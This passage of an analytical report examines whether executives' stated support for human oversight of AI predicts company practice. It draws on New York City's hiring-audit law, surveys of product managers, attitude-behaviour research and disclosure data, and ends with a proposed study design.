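Official checks are rarer than experiments, but New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, allows outsiders to check how employers use automated tools for hiring and promotion. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an employer may use such a tool only if it was audited for bias within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices.

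The law does not require a human to review the AI tool's decisions, so evidence about employers' compliance does not show whether they supervise the tool.

The bias audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. For each group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

selection rate of the group / selection rate of the group selected most often.

If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. The rules don't specify whether the audit should cover only the tool or the whole decision, including how people use the tool's output. This matters because, in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals' choices differed from the AI's recommendations.

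Few employers have published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 in the law's first six months. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 and notices about automated tools from 13.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use automated tools. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) quotes the law's definition, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. A company whose recruiters read every application and treat the AI's score as a minor factor could conclude that it needs neither an audit nor a notice. Real human review may therefore be a legitimate reason to publish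 nothing, but a company with only nominal review could give the same reason.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The New York State Comptroller audited its work from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit, published in December 2025, called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and checked compliance.

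RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that, among 32 companies, the department found one case of non-compliance and the state auditors found 17 potential ones. One company can account for several cases, so the 17 may involve fewer than 17 companies. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

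Enforcement may become stricter. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the department to be more aggressive under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff, though that forecast concerns the department's work in general. Even strict enforcement would not test the quality of human review. An inspector can check a company's website for an audit report, but would need its internal records to learn whether recruiters ever reject the AI's recommendation.

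### What gets in the way inside companies

Business leaders' good intentions do not always influence the people who build and use AI. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product management, about half of whom had the title of product manager. The survey asked which steps respondents had taken to use generative AI responsibly.

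| Step | Share |
|---|---|
| Considered and protected data privacy | 46.9% |
| Took training in ethical or responsible AI | 42.6% |
| Asked about the limits of the data or model | 38.3% |
| Tested for fairness or bias | 30.0% |
| Audited generative AI tools | 25.4% |
| Carried out adversarial testing | 14.2% |
| Took none of the listed steps | 19.8% |

About 80% had therefore taken at least one step, but a single training course was enough to count. Adversarial testing means trying to make a system fail or behave badly, which takes skill, time and usually a team. Some respondents worked in marketing or design and may have had no reason to run such tests themselves, so the 14.2% figure does not mean that the other companies never ran them.

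Most respondents (77%) said that they or their team lacked clarity on what "responsibility" looks like. Fewer named a lack of resources or tools (46%), training (39%) or incentives (37%). The paper's table also shows that 27% said they had no challenges. Since 77% and 27% add up to 104%, at least 4% must have chosen both answers, which suggests that some respondents answered carelessly.

The interviews help explain why a company with a policy may still have little effective review. One product manager trusted that colleagues had already approved a tool as responsible. If those colleagues make the same assumption about him, nobody checks the tool. Another said that promotions depend on releasing products, so employees who stop to raise a concern may harm their careers. Other teams often treat product managers as gatekeepers who can block a release, but the managers saw their role as upholding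 standards that senior leaders set.

Respondents were more likely to report each step if their company had committed leadership, principles or a policy on generative AI. The odds of reporting adversarial testing were 14.4 times as high among those with a policy as among those without one. Smith and colleagues describe this as making testing 14 times more likely, but odds are not the same as probability. If 5% of respondents without a policy carried out such tests, an odds ratio of 14.4 would mean that about 43% of those with a policy did, which is less than nine times the share.

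This is some evidence that policies are not only for show. But the same people reported both the policy and the steps, so someone who thinks well of their employer may have overstated both. Companies may also adopt policies and run tests because they take AI risks seriously.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) found similar obstacles across 161 studies from 2019 to August 2025. Practitioners had become more aware of responsible AI, and the work had become more routine, with toolkits and guidelines in wider use. But practitioners still often lacked training, support from their organisation and tools suited to their product.

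Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. Researchers therefore know a good deal about what practitioners find difficult but have little evidence about which remedies work. Only nine of the studies included participants from Asia.

### Where review has worked

The best field evidence that reviewers can catch an AI's mistakes comes from a public agency's child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, which Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). An algorithm gave call workers a risk score to help them decide which reports of possible mistreatment to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced some wrong scores, so the researchers could see whether the workers noticed.

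The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had information besides the score, from the call and the family's records, and making such judgments was their main job. A manager who approves hundreds of AI-written invoices at the end of the day has no such information, and reviewing invoices is not their main job.

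HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, concluded from a case study that human judgment is indispensable in credit decisions, particularly in ambiguous cases. For example, a loan officer can ask why an applicant's income fell last year and learn that the applicant was on parental leave, which an automated score may not take into account. The finding supports sending unclear cases to a person with time to investigate, but a case study cannot show how many bad decisions that prevents.

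Checking the AI before anyone uses it can also make the reviewer's task easier. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, removing gender and nationality from the AI's inputs reduced gender bias more than warning professionals about a biased system. The preference for Germans remained, however, so the company would still need to monitor the final decisions.

A company can measure how well its own reviewers catch errors by planting some, as Wiles and colleagues did. Airport security services similarly project images of fake weapons onto X-rays of luggage to see whether screeners notice them. If a company planted 50 errors at random among a month's AI-written invoices and its reviewers caught 20, it could estimate that they notice about 40% of such errors, give or take 14 percentage points.

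## How far stated support predicts governance practice

Leaders' support for human oversight predicts practice if companies with supportive leaders are more likely to practise oversight than other companies. To test this, researchers need to know both what each company's leader said and what its people do. Nobody appears to have published a study that links leaders' answers about AI oversight to verified practice at the same companies.

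Comparing percentages from two different surveys cannot show whether leaders' support predicts their companies' practice. If half of the leaders in one survey support a rule and half of the companies in another follow it, the companies that follow it could still be those whose leaders oppose it. A large difference is just as hard to interpret. In Workday's 2023 study, 93% of managers supported human involvement, while 12.4% of companies in the disclosure study reported a human-oversight policy. Both figures would be the same whether the companies with a policy had the most supportive leaders or the least.

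### Why a 93% result cannot tell companies apart

Suppose that 93 of 100 companies have a leader who supports oversight and, for illustration, that 30 of the 100 practise it. The link between the two is strongest if all 30 have supportive leaders:

| | Practises oversight | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader supports oversight | 30 | 63 | 93 |
| Leader does not | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

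Between 25% and 32% of the supporters' companies practise oversight. The share is 32% (30/93) if none of the other seven leaders' companies practise it, and 25% (23/93) if all seven do. Across all the companies the share is 30%, so learning that a company's leader supports oversight would raise an outsider's estimate of the chance that the company practises it to 32% at most.

The usual measure of correlation between two yes-or-no facts is phi, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always go together. If a and b are the two cells in the table's first row, and c and d are the two in its second row, then

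φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

For the table above this is 210/1,169, or 0.18. No other arrangement of the same totals gives a higher figure. In general, if a share p of leaders support oversight and a smaller share q of companies practise it, the highest possible phi is

√(q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q))).

The limit rises quickly as opinion becomes more divided. With 30% of companies practising oversight, it would be:

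| Leaders who support oversight | Highest share of supporters' companies that practise it | Highest phi |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 32% | 0.18 |
| 70% | 43% | 0.43 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.65 |
| 30% | 100% | 1.00 |

Support in Workday's next study was 70%, so its questions could have distinguished between companies better than the first study's. Asking leaders to choose between oversight and speed might divide them more evenly still.

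Support could still be important despite the low limit. In the first table, all 30 companies that practise oversight have leaders who believe in it, so support could even be a necessary condition. But another 63 companies have supportive leaders and don't practise oversight, so something else must separate the two groups. It could be how strongly the leader holds the view, which a yes-or-no count doesn't measure, or something unrelated to the leader.

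### LaPiere's hotels and restaurants

A famous study comparing what people say with what they do has the same problem. In the early 1930s, when prejudice against Chinese people was widespread, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple. They visited 251 hotels, restaurants and similar places, and only one turned them away. Six months later, LaPiere wrote to each place to ask whether it would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 (92%) said no.

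LaPiere found that far more places said they would refuse than did, but he could not have found out whether the answers predicted which places would. At most one of the 128 had refused the couple, so phi, the correlation between answers and behaviour, could not have been higher than 0.03, however consistent the owners were. Many readers nevertheless concluded that attitudes have little to do with behaviour.

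The study has other weaknesses. Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, recount Ronald Dillehay's 1973 objection that the person who answered the letter may not have been the one who served the couple. They also consider the letter a measure of intention, since it asked what the business would do and not how its owner felt about Chinese people. LaPiere's presence may also have helped his companions. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that later readers misunderstood LaPiere, and that his main concern was the danger of using questionnaire answers to predict what people do in specific situations.

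Dillehay's objection applies more strongly to surveys on AI, because the executive who says that a person should check the AI's decisions leaves the checking to somebody several levels below, who may skip it.

The psychologist Donald Campbell suggested in 1963 that the owners in LaPiere's study may not have been inconsistent. Turning away a polite couple at the front desk is harder than refusing guests by letter, so a mildly prejudiced owner would refuse only by letter. Similarly, paying for reviewers is harder than supporting oversight in a survey, so a leader who mildly favours oversight would only express support, while one who cares a great deal would also pay for reviewers. On this account, one should expect a wide gap between support and practice even if leaders' attitudes matter.

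### Matching the question to the act

By the late 1960s psychologists had much better evidence than LaPiere's that attitudes were poor predictors of behaviour. Allan Wicker reviewed the field in 1969 and found that correlations between the two were rarely above 0.30 and often near zero. Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued that researchers had been comparing measures that did not match. They had used general attitudes, for example towards the church, to predict single acts, such as giving it money, when a devout person might give time instead.

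Ajzen and Fishbein's principle of compatibility holds that an attitude predicts an act well only if researchers define both by the same action, target, context and time. Kraus, in *Attitudes and the prediction of behavior*, combined 88 studies and found that attitudes do predict later behaviour. Eight of the studies tested the principle by varying only how well the attitude matched the act. In those eight, according to Ajzen and colleagues, the average correlation with behaviour was 0.54 for attitudes towards the act itself and 0.13 for general attitudes. Squaring these correlations shows that the specific attitudes account for 29% of the variation in behaviour and the general ones for less than 2%.

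Workday's 93% question is very general. It concerns significant decisions made with AI, but it specifies no company, no date and no action more definite than assisting. To match the question to a particular practice, researchers could ask respondents whether, over the next six months, someone in their own department should read every job application before the AI's rejection goes out. They could then compare the answers with that department's records for those six months.

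A general attitude can still predict a broad pattern of behaviour. In a 1974 study by Fishbein and Ajzen, attitudes towards religion were poor predictors of most single religious acts but correlated between 0.61 and 0.71 with a total across 100 acts. A leader's general support for oversight might therefore be a poor predictor of whether the company has one particular safeguard, such as a stop button, but a better predictor of how many of 20 safeguards it has.

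Attitudes predict behaviour better when people have a personal stake. Students' views on a proposed exam correlated between 0.60 and 0.74 with what they did about it if the exam would affect them a lot, and between 0.24 and 0.42 if it would hardly affect them. Executives' stated support for AI oversight should therefore predict their practice better if they would lose a bonus over an AI failure.

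Attitudes also predict behavior better when they come from direct experience. In an experiment with puzzles, the correlation between people's interest in each type and what they later chose to do was above 0.50 if they had tried the puzzles, and about 0.20 if they had only seen solved examples. Many executives have little direct experience with AI, since more than a quarter of those in the four-country survey did not use it in a typical week.

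Kraus also found higher correlations in studies where people reported their own behaviour than in studies that measured it some other way. A survey that asks the same executive about both their support for oversight and their company's practice is therefore likely to make the link look stronger than it is.

### From intention to action

Intentions are closer to behaviour than attitudes are, because a person with an intention has decided to do something. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) brings together six meta-analyses, which are studies that combine the results of earlier ones. Attitudes correlated 0.30 with later behaviour, and intentions 0.42. After researchers accounted for past behaviour, these figures fell to 0.14 and 0.22. What a company did last year may therefore predict what it will do next year better than its leader's opinion does.

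A correlation also doesn't show whether changing someone's mind would change what they do. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran's *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) tests this by combining 47 experiments that strengthened people's intentions. According to Conner and Norman, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations on average and behaviour by 0.36. If both follow a bell curve, the average person in the treated groups scored higher on intention than about 75% of people in the comparison groups, but higher on behaviour than only about 64%.

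Changes in intentions may explain only part of the change in behaviour. In 15 other experiments, behaviour rose by 0.20 although intentions hardly changed (0.07), so the treatments must have worked partly in other ways, for example by making people more confident that they could act.

The video on job losses reduced managers' intention to adopt AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, so by the same ratio it would change their behavior by roughly half as much. This estimate is rough because much of the research on intentions concerns personal habits such as exercise and diet.

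*Implementation intentions* (2015) describes how Sheina Orbell and Sheeran sorted people by whether they intended to act and whether they did, in a two-by-two table like the one above. Most of the gap between intention and action in such tables comes from people who intended to act and didn't, since few people act without intending to. Leaders who support oversight but whose companies do not practise it would belong to the same group.

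Companies often face several of the obstacles that stop individuals from following through. Conner and Norman report that intentions predict behaviour less well when the goal is difficult and, in six of nine tests, when it conflicts with another goal. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (2005), a review of 797 studies, found that attitudes predict behaviour less well when people feel social pressure or find the behaviour difficult. Human review is hard to staff and conflicts with the goal of launching quickly, and most respondents to Workday's 2023 survey felt pressure to adopt more AI.

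Executives also have to act through other people, which further weakens the link between their attitudes and governance practice. Suppose executives' specific attitudes correlate 0.54 with their own decisions, and those decisions correlate 0.40 with what reviewers do. If attitudes affect reviewers only through those decisions, the correlation between executives' attitudes and what reviewers do is 0.54 × 0.40, or about 0.22.

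In 2005, the sociologists Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian reported one of the few tests that compare what employers say with what the same employers do. Young men posed as applicants for entry-level jobs in Milwaukee, some of them presenting a criminal record. A later telephone survey asked the employers about hiring someone with a record. Employers who said they were more likely to hire such a person were no more likely to do so in practice.

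That result is a reason for caution about relying on executives' answers, but it has limits. Each employer dealt with only a few applicants, and a single hiring decision depends on much besides the employer's attitude, including who else applied that week. A weak link between attitudes and decisions would be easier to find with dozens of decisions per employer, which AI logs could provide.

### Ethics codes and committed managers

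Companies had written ethics codes long before they had AI policies, and studies of whether those codes work have conflicting results. *Business codes and unethical behavior* (2009) contrasts a survey of 545 employees and 25 managers at eight companies, which found codes ineffective, with a survey of 766 working Americans, which linked codes to fewer violations. In *The Effectiveness of Business Codes*, Kaptein and Schwartz attribute the conflicting results to differing definitions, weak data and methods, and a lack of theory.

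Vandenbroucke (2024) reviews the codes that companies impose on their suppliers and notes that the evidence for their effect on labour conditions is also inconsistent. A company that buys its AI from a vendor has a similar problem, because it has to influence people it doesn't employ.

In *Toward Effective Codes* (2011), Muel Kaptein found that having a code explained very little of the variation in how much unethical behaviour employees observed, and that some codes did harm. A fuller model explained 32% of the variation by adding the code's content, how often and how well the company communicated it, and whether senior and local managers made it part of the organisation.

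If AI policies work like ethics codes, adopting one is the least important step, and 98% of large American companies report having done so. Companies seem to communicate their AI policies poorly. *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice* (Fowler, 2026) describes an earlier set of 1,000 companies from the Thomson Reuters Foundation's project. Of those with an AI strategy, 76% reported oversight by management, but only 41% made their AI policies accessible to employees or required employees to acknowledge them.

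The clearest sign that leaders' commitment can matter comes from *Integrated and decoupled corporate social performance* (1999), in which Gary Weaver, Linda Treviño and Philip Cochran used survey and archival data to study companies' formal ethics programmes. They distinguished between practices that a company can easily decouple from its daily work and practices built into that work. For example, a company can set up a telephone line for reporting misconduct without changing anybody's job, whereas managers notice if ethics counts in their performance reviews.

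Outside pressure tended to produce easily decoupled ethics programmes, while top managers' commitment was associated with both easily decoupled and integrated ones. Leaders' attitudes were thus more closely linked to practice than most of the psychology would suggest. A plausible reason is that commitment to an ethics programme means giving it attention and resources, which managers do to very different degrees, so it can distinguish between companies in a way that agreement with a popular statement cannot.

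The link between managers' commitment and successful ethics programmes is weaker evidence that stated support in surveys like Workday's predicts practice, because a leader can call oversight important without committing anything to it. A successful ethics programme could also be what makes managers more committed.

### Law, sector and size

Outsiders can learn a company's sector, size and legal duties without asking its leaders anything. In the disclosure study by Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, companies in different sectors differed widely in whether they reported following at least one AI governance framework:

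| Sector | Companies | Report following a framework |
|---|---|---|
| Communication services | 244 | 34.4% |
| Information technology | 355 | 26.6% |
| Financials | 192 | 24.1% |
| Industrials | 355 | 9.7% |
| Energy | 278 | 2.9% |
| All sectors | 2,972 | 13% |

Learning that a company is in communication services raises the estimate from 13% to 34%, while learning that it is in energy lowers it to 3%. In the earlier example, support for oversight could change the estimate by only two percentage points. The comparison is slightly unfair because reporting a framework is not the same as practising oversight, but it shows that a characteristic can be much more useful for prediction when companies differ in it.

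The researchers suggest that media, telecoms, technology and finance companies formalise their controls earlier because they use AI more. If having an AI strategy is a fair sign of using AI, greater use can't be the whole explanation. About 65% of communication services companies reported a strategy, compared with 25% in energy. If every company with a framework also had a strategy, about 53% of the communication services companies with a strategy would follow a framework, compared with 12% in energy.

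Financial companies, such as banks and insurers, are more likely than others to report a formal registry of their AI models. About 13% of those in the sample do, compared with 2% of all other companies. They make up 31% of the companies that report a registry, or roughly 25 of 80. Regulation may have contributed, since American bank supervisors told banks in 2011 to keep an inventory of the models they use, long before most companies thought about governing AI.

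Law also appears to influence which frameworks companies choose. Of the companies that cite a framework, 53% name the EU's AI Act, 12% a risk management framework from the American standards agency NIST, and 10% international standards. Nearly half of those naming the Act operate outside the EU. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO conclude that companies are much more likely to follow a framework when a law requires it, and see this as an argument for mandatory reporting.

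These figures are not enough to conclude that a legal duty changes practice. The 53% is a share of the 13% of companies that cite any framework, so only about 7% of all the companies name the Act. Some may name it because it is well known, or because it binds them whatever they think of it. The Act was also still coming into force in stages when the researchers collected their data, so a company could cite it before most of its duties applied. To establish an effect, researchers would have to compare similar companies with and without the duty, or the same companies before and after it took effect.

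Fowler also sees a regional pattern in the earlier data, with companies in Europe, the Middle East and Africa generally ahead in publishing AI policies, probably because of the Act. In the Americas, 38% of companies had published one. But European companies may publish more about their governance in general, and the data don't show how much of the lead is due to the Act.

Larger companies were more likely to report AI governance resources, but size may not explain the whole difference. Of companies worth at least $50 billion, 46.5% reported staff or other resources dedicated to AI governance, compared with 22% of those worth less than $2 billion. For independent AI ethics resources, the figures were 16.4% and 6%. Large companies can afford more specialists, but they also publish longer reports, which give a language model more text in which to find evidence. Some of the difference may also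 be regional, because 45% of the large companies were in North America and half of the small ones were in Asia.

All these patterns are associations in what companies disclose, and energy companies may supervise their AI just as carefully without writing about it.

Better evidence that law can change behaviour comes from a 1950s survey of hotels by the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that fights antisemitism. It found religious discrimination at 8% of the hotels examined in New York, which vigorously enforced a law against it, and at 45% of those in neighbouring Vermont, which had no such law. States that pass and enforce these laws may have fewer prejudiced hotel owners to begin with, but a difference of 37 percentage points is hard to attribute to that alone.

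Enforcement matters in AI too. New York City requires audits of some automated hiring tools, yet students found audit reports from only 18 of 391 employers. Weaver, Treviño and Cochran associated outside pressure with practices that are easily separated from a company's daily work, and a weakly enforced law may produce practices of this kind.

Incidents could predict stricter or weaker oversight. A company may add reviewers after an AI system fails, as Zapier's survey weakly suggests, or the system may have failed because it had too few reviewers. A single survey cannot show whether the incident or the level of oversight came first.

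Outside review has the same difficulty, because well-governed companies have less to fear from inviting an auditor. If a regulator inspected companies in random order, researchers could avoid this problem by comparing the companies already inspected with those still waiting.

### A study that would answer the question

Researchers could test whether leaders' answers predict practice with a study of five steps:

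1. Draw a random sample of companies that use AI for the same decision, such as rejecting job applicants.
2. Ask the responsible executive at each company whether a person there should read every application before a rejection goes out, even if this delays replies by three days. Put the same question to the manager who supervises the reviewers.
3. Have auditors who don't know the answers use the software's logs to count how many rejected applications a person opened first. The auditors also plant some wrongly rejected applications and record how many the reviewers catch.
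4. Repeat the count a year later.
5. Test whether the answers improve a forecast of the second count that already uses the first count, sector, size and legal duties.

The question in step 2 mentions a cost so that leaders' answers will vary. Suppose the study covers 500 companies, 30% of which practise full review. If 93% of leaders said yes, only 35 companies would be left to compare with the rest, and the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about 16 percentage points. If leaders split evenly, it would be about 8 points.

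Asking both the executive and the manager would show where stated support stops predicting practice. If the manager's answer predicts whether human review takes place and the executive's does not, senior support is not reaching the managers who supervise the work. Auditors should also count other safeguards, such as training and the power to stop the system, because an executive's general attitude may predict the number of safeguards better than it predicts any one of them.

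Researchers need the first count because leaders may describe what their company already does. An executive whose staff read every application has reason to say that they should. If the executive's answer no longer helps predict later practice once researchers know the first count, it only reflected what the company was already doing. Companies that replace the responsible executive during the year would offer a further test, because a new leader with different views should change the company's practice if those views matter.

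Being surveyed could change what leaders do. Conner and Norman cite studies in which asking people about a behaviour made them more likely to do it. Survey researchers could check for this by auditing another random group of companies whose leaders they had not surveyed.

The hardest part of testing whether stated support predicts practice would be getting access to company logs. Companies that agree to share their logs probably have less to hide, and a sample without badly governed companies would tend to make leaders' answers look less predictive than they are. A regulator with the power to demand records could avoid this problem.

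Researchers without such power could copy the Milwaukee experiment. Testers would apply for jobs, ask for a person to reconsider any automated rejection, and record whether anyone did. The method doesn't need the company's permission, though it takes up the time of staff who have not agreed to take part. It would miss some good practice, because a company could have staff read every application carefully before rejecting it and still ignore requests to reconsider.
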